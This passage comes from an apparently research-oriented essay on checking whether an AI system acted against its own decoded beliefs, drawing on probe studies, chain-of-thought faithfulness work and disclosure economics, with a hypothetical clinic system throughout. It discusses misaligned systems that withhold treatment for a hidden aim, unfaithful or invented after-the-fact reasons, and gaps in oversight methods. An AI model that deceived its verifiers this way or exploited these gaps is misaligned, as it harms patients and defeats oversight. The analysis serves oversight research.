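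In many of the games, the verifier doesn't need the probe. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one move earns more whatever the opponent does. No belief about the opponent's next move can justify choosing the other, dominated move. Since the best response earned more than the model did in about 95% of all games, a model must have given some probability to a dominated move in at least 45% of them, though perhaps only a little.

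The scoring does not rule out mistaken beliefs. A model that wrongly thought the opponent was about to switch moves would earn less than the best response to the decoded belief, even if it chose well given what it believed. The researchers trained the probe to predict the opponent's true strategy, so it finds the most accurate estimate it can extract from the activations, and the model may have acted on a worse one. The probe may even have computed the estimate itself, because a simple predictor given only the game's history did almost as well. However, when the researchers asked the models to estimate the opponent's strategy, the best response to the stated estimate also beat the models' play.

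### Could the models have expected the opponent to adapt?

A move that is dominated in a single round can still be sensible in a repeated game. The prompt included the statement that "players may adapt their strategies as they play more rounds" and did not give the number of rounds left. A model might therefore give up points now to influence the opponent's later moves.

In the example game that the researchers give with their prompt, the model's payoffs are:

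| Model's move | If the opponent plays A | If the opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| B | 9.6 | 7.9 |

B is better by at least 3.5 points in any single round. But suppose the opponent has mostly been playing B, and the model believes that playing A once would persuade the opponent to play A for the next three rounds. The model would expect to give up 3.5 points now and then gain 1.7 points in each of those rounds, or 5.1 in total. Playing A would then be right under the belief-relative criterion, even though the belief would be false because these opponents never adapted.

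Some of the evidence does not fit this excuse. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but gave B much less when B was best, even if the decoded belief clearly favoured B. The payoffs were random, so a plan to influence the opponent would favour B as often as A. The researchers also swapped the labels, so that B came first in the prompt, and Llama still favoured the letter A. A belief about adaptation cannot explain that preference, although it might explain some of the other poor moves.

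The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a model whose activations outsiders cannot read. Playing the best response to its stated belief would have raised its expected payoff 8.5% of the time in games with two moves and 28.1% of the time in games with three. The increase looks more like difficulty in working out the best choice than a deliberate sacrifice of points. If the possibility of adaptation were a good reason to sacrifice points, we might expect a more capable model to do so in the simpler games too.

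The cleanest way to settle the question would be to tell the model that the next round is the last. A belief about how the opponent will adapt would then give the model no reason to sacrifice points, so any remaining poor moves would need another explanation.

### Does the model act on the belief the probe reads?

To test whether the decoded belief affects the model's choices, the researchers used the probe's weights to push the model's activations towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy. Its choices moved closer to those it made when the opponent really had that strategy in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. But when they pushed gpt-oss towards believing that an opponent held a stronger card in a poker game, its bets moved in the expected direction no more often than chance.

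The weak effect could mean that the models make little use of their belief about the opponent, or that they use a representation that the probe captures only in part. One variant of the game gives some reason to suspect the second. The opponent was one of two types with different payoffs, and identifying the type took several steps of reasoning. The probes read the type poorly, sometimes barely better than chance, yet Llama chose the best move against the true type in 94% of games and Qwen in 86%. The researchers suggest that the models may have chosen an action directly from the payoffs and past moves, without forming a belief about the type. A verifier who judged those moves by the decoded type would have relied on a belief that the models might not have needed.

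The researchers reply that a partial reading does not undermine their main finding. They argue that an accurate estimate was available in a form later layers could easily use, so a model that didn't use it failed to turn its information into good actions. That is a fair point about performance, but a model can pass the belief-relative criterion by acting sensibly on a poor estimate, even if its activations contain a better one. To show that a model acted against its belief, the verifier needs evidence that the model relied on the decoded estimate.

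*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing that evidence. In each of five rounds, a language model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then learned which one the user preferred. It had to infer how much the user cared about departure time, duration, stops and price. The main experiment compared two versions of Google's Gemma-2 9B, one that had learned to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and one that had learned from the user's true choices.

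The researchers decoded each model's belief about the user's preferences and put it into the expected-utility formula. They then measured how often the resulting recommendation matched the ideal assistant's:

| Training | Model's own recommendations | Best choice by its decoded beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the ideal assistant | 84% | 86% |
| The user's true choices | 69% | 78% |

The model trained on the ideal assistant did almost as well as its decoded beliefs allowed. The other model had information about the user that it did not act on.

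Next, the researchers inserted new beliefs, such as a strong preference for cheap flights, by mixing in activations from cases where that belief was warranted. They scored whether each model changed its recommendation when the new belief justified a change and kept it otherwise. The model trained on the ideal assistant scored 0.77 and the other 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the recommendations. Editing a single layer at a single word also failed, which suggests that the belief is spread over many places, so a failed edit in one place is weak evidence that the model ignores a belief.

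The model trained on the user's choices may have formed another estimate of the user's preferences, which the probe did not read, and based its recommendations sensibly on that. This estimate would have to be worse than the decoded one, because the recommendations were worse than the decoded estimate would support. The model would fail the belief-relative criterion if it ignored the better estimate, but not if it sensibly followed the worse one.

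The two models began as the same model and differed only in what they learned from. Inserting the better-trained model's beliefs into the other raised its score from 0.52 to 0.61, still well below the better-trained model's 0.77. Training therefore seems to have affected both the quality of the beliefs and how well each model used them. A verifier can't assume that a probe that reads the operative belief in one version of a model will still do so after further training.

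### A gap that narrows as the belief blurs

Okcu and colleagues measured the belief–action gap in 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in their grid world. For each decision, they compared the model's move without reasoning to its move after reasoning. They also split the expected loss into the belief–action gap and the value of perfect information.

In the clinic example, with a 90% chance of infection and a 2% chance of allergy, treating everyone is worth about 7.8. Someone who knew each patient's true state would treat only the infected patients without an allergy, which is worth 0.882 × 10, or about 8.8. A system that withholds the drug therefore does 8.8 worse than someone with perfect knowledge. Only 7.8 of this, the belief–action gap, can count against the system. The other 1.0 is the value of perfect information.

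After reasoning, the gap in the grid world fell while the value of perfect information rose:

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions fit the decoded belief better without making that belief more precise. The probes became much less accurate after reasoning. In situations absent from their training data, they identified the agent's exact square 13.1% of the time, down from 34.8% before reasoning.

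The model is unlikely to have become so unsure of the agent's position, because the prompt showed the whole grid with that position marked. The activations at the end of the reasoning may instead represent the position in a way that the probe reads less well. An overly uncertain reading can narrow the gap by itself. If the clinic's probe returned 0.5 for infection when the system's belief was 0.9, the apparent gap from withholding would fall from 7.8 to 3.1 and the value of perfect information would rise from 1.0 to 1.8, although neither the system's belief nor its action had changed. The grid results follow the same pattern, so some of the improvement may be an artefact of the probes.

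Multiplying the separate probabilities for the agent's position, the key and the door adds to the problem. Suppose a model thinks it is equally likely to be beside the key without having picked it up or beside the door with the key in hand. Multiplying gives a probability of one quarter to being at the door without the key. The model has ruled out that situation, in which it should turn back. The method does no harm when every component is nearly certain, but the components were less often nearly certain after reasoning.

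The values that Okcu and colleagues inferred from the model's own moves are also uncertain. They used one set for moves before reasoning and another for moves after. On new situations, these values predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The larger gap before reasoning may therefore be partly due to inferred values that described the model poorly.

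Estimating values in this way would also hide a bad aim. If an agent always walked away from the goal, a verifier using this method would infer that it valued distant squares, and the gap could be close to zero. To check whether the agent served its principal, the verifier would instead value each square by the number of steps left to the goal. This test is possible in Okcu and colleagues' grid because they could calculate the shortest routes.

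An unread belief might explain some of the remaining gap. While the model was reasoning, the researchers repeatedly asked it six basic questions about adjacent walls, the key and the door, and recorded which move it would make if it had to choose at once. Its preferred move changed 682 times in the cases they questioned, but its answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those times. A model could answer all six questions correctly and still turn the wrong way because it was mistaken about where a corridor led.

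Three other moves are much harder to justify, because the model walked into a wall that it correctly described when asked. Walking into a wall left the model where it was, and it could not learn anything by trying because the whole grid was visible. No plausible belief about the maze would make that better than a useful move. But the model answered the questions in a separate run, so it may not have registered the wall when it moved. It also chose its moves with some randomness, which may explain an occasional bad one.

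Editing the written reasoning changed the model's moves much more often than editing its activations. The researchers added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given a probability below 70% to the move it would otherwise have made, it always switched to the suggested one. When that probability was at least 95%, it still switched 62.5% of the time. Pushing the activations towards a target move worked in only 3.6% of trials, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. So in models that reason in writing, a verifier who reads only the activations may miss the belief that decides the action.

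### One belief behind sixteen answers

A different approach is to infer the belief from a model's answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for three judgments of how likely something was and 13 decisions that depended on it. They tested whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers.

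For the most capable models, a belief inferred from one kind of answer ranked pairs of cases correctly on the other kind between 80% and 95% of the time. Less capable models were much harder to predict. If one belief about the patient accounts for nearly all of a model's decisions, an unread belief is less likely to be responsible for any of them.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in different ways. A model might be asked to recommend a test if the probability of disease was above one third, told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. All three descriptions imply a threshold of one third. The weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept the bet, while the strongest model showed little difference.

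A hidden fact about the patient cannot explain that difference, because the patient's file was the same each time and any evidence the model found in it should have affected all three decisions equally. The verifier can therefore rule out unread beliefs about the case by changing only the description. An unread belief about the bet itself, or risk aversion, might still explain the difference.

Unlike probes, the method cannot detect a belief that never affects the system's answers. If the clinic system believed that a patient was allergic but its answers never reflected this, the inferred belief would not include the allergy. Only reading the activations could reveal that the system was knowingly doing harm.

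Smolin and Wilder also found that a model can reach different beliefs about the same case. They had two models reason about each case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. A verifier should therefore read the belief in the same run that produced the action. Otherwise, an apparent gap between belief and action may come from comparing different runs.

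### What causes a real gap?

If the verifier has ruled out a faulty reading and any unread belief that could justify the action, then the system chose an action that was worse for the principal according to its own beliefs. It may have made a random error, been biased towards an irrelevant feature of the options, been unable to work out which action was best, or been pursuing a different aim.

Only a different aim is a misalignment of motive. The other causes can do the principal just as much harm, but they need different remedies. A verifier can start to separate them by changing the conditions and seeing whether the bad choice persists:

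| Cause | Repeat the case | Change an irrelevant label or wording | Allow more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The choice usually changes | Little effect | May help |
| Bias | The choice persists | The choice often changes | May help |
| Limited computation | The choice may vary | Little effect | Usually helps |
| Different aim | The choice persists | Little effect | Does not help |

Llama's preference for the letter A is clearly a bias, and the weaker models' reluctance to bet may be one too. Limited computation is a good explanation for GPT-5.4 mini's trouble with a third move. Bias and limited computation can also overlap. The preference for particular letters mostly disappeared in models that reasoned in writing before answering, perhaps because a model relies on habit when it has too little computation to work out the answer.

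A model may have a different aim without being malicious. In the example game, if the opponent plays B, playing A gives the model 3.5 fewer points and the opponent 3.6 more. A model that cared equally about both players' points would choose A if it was more than 96% sure that the opponent would play B. This would be generous, but it would not serve a principal who wanted the model to maximise its own score. A model that expected the opponent to reciprocate in later rounds might also choose A. Telling both models that the next round was the last would distinguish them, because only the generous one would still have its reason to play A.

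None of these studies establishes that a model had a different aim. The researchers who ran the matrix games considered whether training models to follow instructions might have shifted their objective away from maximising points. But they compared these models with versions that lacked this training only on how well they formed beliefs, not on how well they played. Okcu and colleagues estimated the values from the model's own moves, so their estimates would have absorbed a different aim without revealing it. Smolin and Wilder's method could reveal one in some cases. If a model required a stronger belief than its instructions called for, no matter how the researchers described the decision, it might not be giving the two kinds of error the weights the principal had chosen. It might also have misunderstood the instructions in the same way each time.

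The errors are also consistent with imprecise calculation, because small mistakes can reverse only close decisions. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that their models departed from the ideal assistant more often when the assistant had no clear favourite. When the model trained on the ideal assistant got a recommendation wrong, it gave the second-best flight an average probability of 52% and the worst one 17%.

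In the clinic, treating a patient loses only about 1 when the system puts the chance of an allergy at 20%, so a system that sometimes does this may just be imprecise. When it puts the chance at 60%, treating the patient loses about 20. If the system treats these patients just as often, imprecision is a poor explanation, and the verifier should look for a bias or a different aim.

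## Can the model supply the missing reason, and what should be done if it cannot?

A verifier who cannot tell whether an unread belief justified an action can ask the system why it acted. The answer may be incomplete or false, but it gives the verifier a specific belief to look for.

### From a claimed reason to a verdict

When a verdict is undetermined, the verifier can take four steps:

1. Ask the system why it acted, what evidence it relied on and how probable it thought the key fact was.
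2. Look for that evidence in the recorded inputs, and run the case again without it.
3. Train a probe for the belief the system named, and apply it to the activations saved when the system acted.
4. Recompute the regret interval with the new reading.

Suppose the clinic system put a patient's chance of infection at 90% but withheld the antibiotic. When the verifier asks why, the system replies that the notes mention a bad reaction years ago and that it put the chance of an allergy at 30%. That is above the 18% break-even credence, so the claim would excuse the action if it were true.

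The verifier finds the line in the notes, and reruns of the case without it show that it changed the decision. *Position* (2026) describes a similar check for a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The researcher changes the factor described as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. Reruns don't show why the line mattered, so the verifier still needs the probe.

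The probe has to read the activations from the original decision, because the verifier's question could lead the system to form a belief about allergies that it didn't have when it acted. A reading of 30% would confirm the excuse. A reading of 4% would mean that withholding had lost between 6.8 and 7.3, so the action was wrong if the reading is sound. If no probe works, the verdict stays undetermined.

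If the verifier can't find the line in the notes, the claim may still excuse the action. The system may have misread a sentence about the patient's mother or invented the line afterwards. If the probe shows that the system put the chance of an allergy at 30% when it acted, withholding was right by its own beliefs, however poor its evidence was. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) draws a similar distinction for written reasoning, which can contain a false intermediate conclusion and still reflect how the model reached its answer.

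A true reason can also mislead. The system might mention only the old reaction when the file also contains a later test that ruled the allergy out. If the system had read both entries, its credence at the time would reflect both. So finding the reaction in the notes is not enough to show that the action was justified.

### When silence counts against the system

Suppose the system gives no reason. Economists have worked out when silence should count against someone, mostly by studying sellers who know more about a product than buyers do.

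Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but may say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He therefore does best to reveal the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about his product to report. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell that something is missing, the buyer assumes the missing facts are very unfavourable.

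A system that relied on a line in the notes is in a similar position to the apple seller. It can easily point to the line, and the verifier can check it. If the system is trying to get cleared and still gives no reason, there was probably no such line. This inference fails if the system isn't trying to get cleared, because it might then give no reason even when it has a perfect excuse.

Grossman limits his result to claims that are easy to make and check. A doctor who knows a great deal about ulcers can't prove it to a patient without teaching her several years of medicine. He could say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but she couldn't check that. An AI system has the same difficulty if it suspects an allergy because of faint patterns across thousands of training cases, and it may not be able to explain the belief in words, even to an expert.

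Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their firm's earnings. In the resulting model, which Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a manager may know nothing and, if so, can't prove it. Smith notes that the model also covers a manager who is informed but can't credibly convey what he knows.

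One of Smith's exercises shows the effect. Suppose an asset is worth 0, 50 or 100, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the seller knows its value half the time. A seller who knows that it is worth 50 or 100 says so, while one who knows that it is worthless keeps quiet. Four out of five silent sellers are therefore uninformed, and their assets are worth 50 on average, so buyers will pay a silent seller 40. The seller of a worthless asset gains by staying silent because buyers can't distinguish her from the uninformed sellers. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same pattern in several later models. Full disclosure fails when nobody knows how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that she has none.

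Uncertainty about the audience can also keep people quiet, according to *Silence is Safest* (2018). A system that doesn't know whether its verifier worries more about missed treatments or allergic reactions may not know which reason would help its case.

The verifier can learn more from the system's silence by making reasons easier to prove. If the system can cite any line of the file and any entry in a complete log of its searches, it will have fewer good reasons that it can't point to. Its silence is still weak evidence about beliefs it acquired in training.

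### Do stated reasons match what drove the answer?

A reason the system gives may have had nothing to do with its choice. The usual test is to add a hint to a question and see whether the model mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which language models often followed such a hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a misleading hint changes the model's answer while the written reasoning stays almost the same.

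*Faithfulness as Information Flow* generalizes this by requiring that the prompt affect the answer only through the written reasoning. This condition resembles the screening-off test, with the reasoning in place of the decoded beliefs. If a hint still helps to predict the answer once the reasoning is known, the reasoning is incomplete.

Other tests change the reasoning instead of the question. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two by Lanham and colleagues. One asks the model for an answer before it has reasoned, and the other inserts mistakes into its reasoning. If the answer stays the same in both tests, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it. Boppana and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

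Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, may report their reasons more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without this training. But that comparison used only one kind of hint, on one multiple-choice exam. The evidence on model size is less clear because two of these reviews disagree about what Lanham and others found. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that larger models' reasoning was less faithful in their tests, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that they found roughly the opposite.

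Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, according to work by Emmons and by Von Arx cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. In the clinic, a system that has to adjust a dose for weight, age and kidney function may need to write out the steps, but it can read one line about an allergy and withhold the drug without writing anything. Its stated reason may therefore be least reliable for simple excuses like the allergy, which are the kind the verifier wants to check.

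*Lie to Me* also reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A rate measured on exam questions therefore won't apply to the clinic, and the verifier would have to measure the rate there. For example, the verifier could run the system on 500 files, with and without a remark that the ward manager wants fewer prescriptions. If the remark reverses 40 decisions and the system mentions the remark in 12 of them, the system reports this influence 30% of the time. Even a high rate would apply only to influences the verifier had thought to plant.

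### Can outcomes show who knows more?

Sometimes the verifier has a second opinion to compare with the system's choice, perhaps from a doctor or another AI system. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an observer can tell which of two agents is better informed. A decision-maker picks an option, an adviser recommends one, and the observer sees only the result of the option picked. One agent is better informed if it knows everything the other knows, plus something that leads to better choices.

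If both agents do what they think best, their record may not show who knows more. In Babichenko's example, a safe option pays 2 and a risky one pays 1 or 3. In a third of the rounds, both agents choose the safe option. In another third, both choose the risky one, and it succeeds 80% of the time. In the remaining rounds, the decision-maker chooses the safe option although the adviser recommends the risky one. If the adviser is better informed, the risky option would have succeeded in 80% of these disputed rounds, but if the decision-maker is, it would have succeeded in only 40%. The record is the same in both cases because nobody took the risky option in those rounds.

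The observer can do better if both agents care only about winning the test. When there are two options and the results are always positive, the observer adds the result to a running score if the agents choose the same option and subtracts it if they choose differently. The decision-maker wins if the long-run average is zero or more, so she tries to match the adviser, who tries to avoid a match. If she knows at least as much as he does, she can guarantee an average of zero by choosing each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected result. If he knows more, she can't get those probabilities right every time, and he can push the average below zero. The test works only if they choose at the same moment.

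The test also rewards bad decisions. Suppose everyone knows that one option pays 9 and the other pays 1. If the decision-maker always took the 9, she would lose the test because the adviser would always recommend the other option. Her best strategy is to take the better option only 10% of the time, for an average result of 1.8. Babichenko proves that with two options, no test that scores each round and averages the scores can both identify the better-informed agent and guarantee more than half of the achievable welfare, and a coin toss between the options already achieves half.

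When one agent chooses after seeing the other's choice, no such averaging test works in general. The test does work in cases like the clinic's, with one safe option and one risky one, if the adviser speaks first. A better-informed decision-maker can then take the risky option whenever the adviser wrongly warns against it, and the result will show that the adviser was wrong. If the decision-maker goes first and plays safe, the adviser cannot prove that the risk was worth taking. A clinic that wants to compare its system with a doctor should therefore record the doctor's advice before the system acts.

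Forecasts are a better solution. Babichenko suggests asking both agents to predict the result of the action the decision-maker takes, then selecting the agent with the lower average squared error. An honest forecast minimises an agent's expected error, and extra information reduces it further, so the better-informed agent is selected without having to choose badly. A small reward for good results gives the decision-maker a reason to keep choosing well.

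In the clinic, withholding the drug is always worth 0, so forecasting its result is trivial. The clinic can instead ask the system for the probability that a later allergy test will be positive. If 30% of the patients from whom it withheld the drug turn out to be allergic, forecasting 30% for each gives an average squared error of 0.21, while forecasting 2% gives 0.29.

The system should record a forecast for every patient when it decides, before anyone asks for a reason, so that it can't later choose a credence to suit its action. If it forecast a 4% chance of an allergy and withheld the drug, it can't justify that decision later by claiming it believed the chance was 30%. Accurate forecasts don't show that the system has good aims, though, because a saboteur who knew exactly which patients were allergic could also forecast accurately.

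### How suspicious is one unexplained action?

If the verdict is still undetermined, the verifier has to decide what to do about the system without knowing whether it is at fault. The verifier should first estimate the probability that the system is at fault.

Suppose 5% of systems are faulty. Faulty systems withhold the drug in 30% of cases like this one, and sound systems withhold it in 5%. A faulty system is then six times as likely as a sound one to withhold the drug, so a single withholding raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 24%. A second, independent withholding raises it to about 65%, and a third to about 92%.

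These figures hold only if the cases don't share a source of evidence, such as the same mistaken warning in every file.

The verifier also has to count the cases where the system gave the drug. Each is weak evidence that the system is sound, because sound systems treat 95% of such patients and faulty ones treat 70%. If the system withholds the drug in one of ten independent cases, the probability of a fault is about 2%, lower than before the verifier looked at any of them. A verifier who looked only at the surprising decision would put the probability at 24%.

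A system's failure to explain can be weighed in the same way. Suppose sound systems can point to checkable evidence for 80% of the treatments they withhold, and faulty systems for 20%, since evidence can sometimes be found to justify even a bad decision. After one withheld treatment, a failure to explain raises the probability of a fault from 24% to 56%, while a reason that checks out lowers it to 7%. If sound systems can explain only 40% of these decisions, a failure to explain raises the probability only to 30%. For a verifier, Dye's point means that silence is weaker evidence of a fault when sound systems are less able to prove their reasons.

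### Who bears the burden of proof?

A verifier who presumes innocence clears every action that some unread belief could justify. A badly motivated system could then withhold treatment and claim a suspicion that nobody can read. The limit on excuses would expose a system that did this too often, but it doesn't help with a single action where the stakes are very high.

Presuming fault means condemning every action that the system can't explain. If developers train systems on those verdicts, a sound system that can't express its evidence may learn to give the drug to patients it thinks are allergic. It may also learn to offer whatever reason the verifier is most likely to accept, which would make its explanations less useful. It would be better, as *Position* suggests, to reward reasoning that correctly implies how the model behaves when the decisive factor changes.

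Which presumption does less harm depends largely on how many of its decisions a sound system can explain. Suppose each system handles 1,000 such cases. A faulty system withholds the drug in 300, losing about 7.8 each time. Since 5% of systems are faulty, preventing all of these losses would save an average of 117 per system. A sound system withholds the drug in 50 cases. We assume that treating those patients instead would lose 5.8 each, as it would for a patient with a 30% chance of an allergy. If sound systems can't explain 42% of these decisions and those patients are treated as a result, the average loss is about 116 per system, which nearly cancels the saving. On these figures, presuming fault is worthwhile only if sound systems can explain at least 58% of their decisions to withhold the drug.

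Harsher penalties for silence may not produce more explanations either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who must pay damages to buyers for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. Higher damages, or a higher chance of being caught, make the seller disclose less often, presumably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller stays silent. That mechanism has no obvious counterpart in the clinic, so the result is more a warning that penalties could backfire there than a prediction that they will.

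### Stakes and reversibility

The verifier doesn't have to choose one presumption for every purpose. Let F be the cost of a response if the system is sound, and M its net benefit if the system is faulty. The response is better than doing nothing if the probability of a fault is above

**p\* = F / (F + M)**

which has the same form as the break-even credence for the drug. With some invented costs:

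| Response | Cost if the system is sound | Net benefit if it is faulty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves similar decisions for a week | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Suspend the system for a month | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Retire the system | 400 | 100 | 80% |

One unexplained withholding (24%) justifies asking a doctor to approve similar decisions, but not suspending the system. Two independent ones (65%) justify suspending it. After three, retiring the system is the best of these responses.

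Higher stakes lower the threshold for requiring a doctor's approval. If approval would prevent ten times as much harm, the threshold falls from 10% to about 1%. Since 5% of systems are faulty to begin with, which is already above that threshold, the clinic should require approval even before the system has done anything suspicious.

A mistake does less harm if the clinic can undo it. Suppose the clinic can lift the suspension after a week, once it has trained an allergy probe, which reduces the harm of suspending a sound system from 30 to 7.5. If the benefit stays the same, the threshold drops from 40% to 14%, and a single unexplained withholding is enough to meet it. Retiring a system is hard to undo, so it should require much stronger evidence.

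The patient's treatment has to be decided before anyone knows whether the system is sound. Suppose sound systems withhold the drug only when their credence in an allergy is at least 18%, and those credences are accurate on average. If this system has a 76% chance of being sound, the patient has at least a 14% chance of having the allergy. At that probability, the blood test, which costs 1 and reveals any allergy, is well worth ordering whether or not the system turns out to be at fault.

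The clinic can usually give a withheld antibiotic a few hours later, but it can't reverse a severe allergic reaction. The clinic can therefore let the system withhold the drug and ask for its reason afterwards. When the system proposes treating a patient whose allergy status is in doubt, the clinic should ask for the system's credence in an allergy, and check that credence, before anyone gives the drug.
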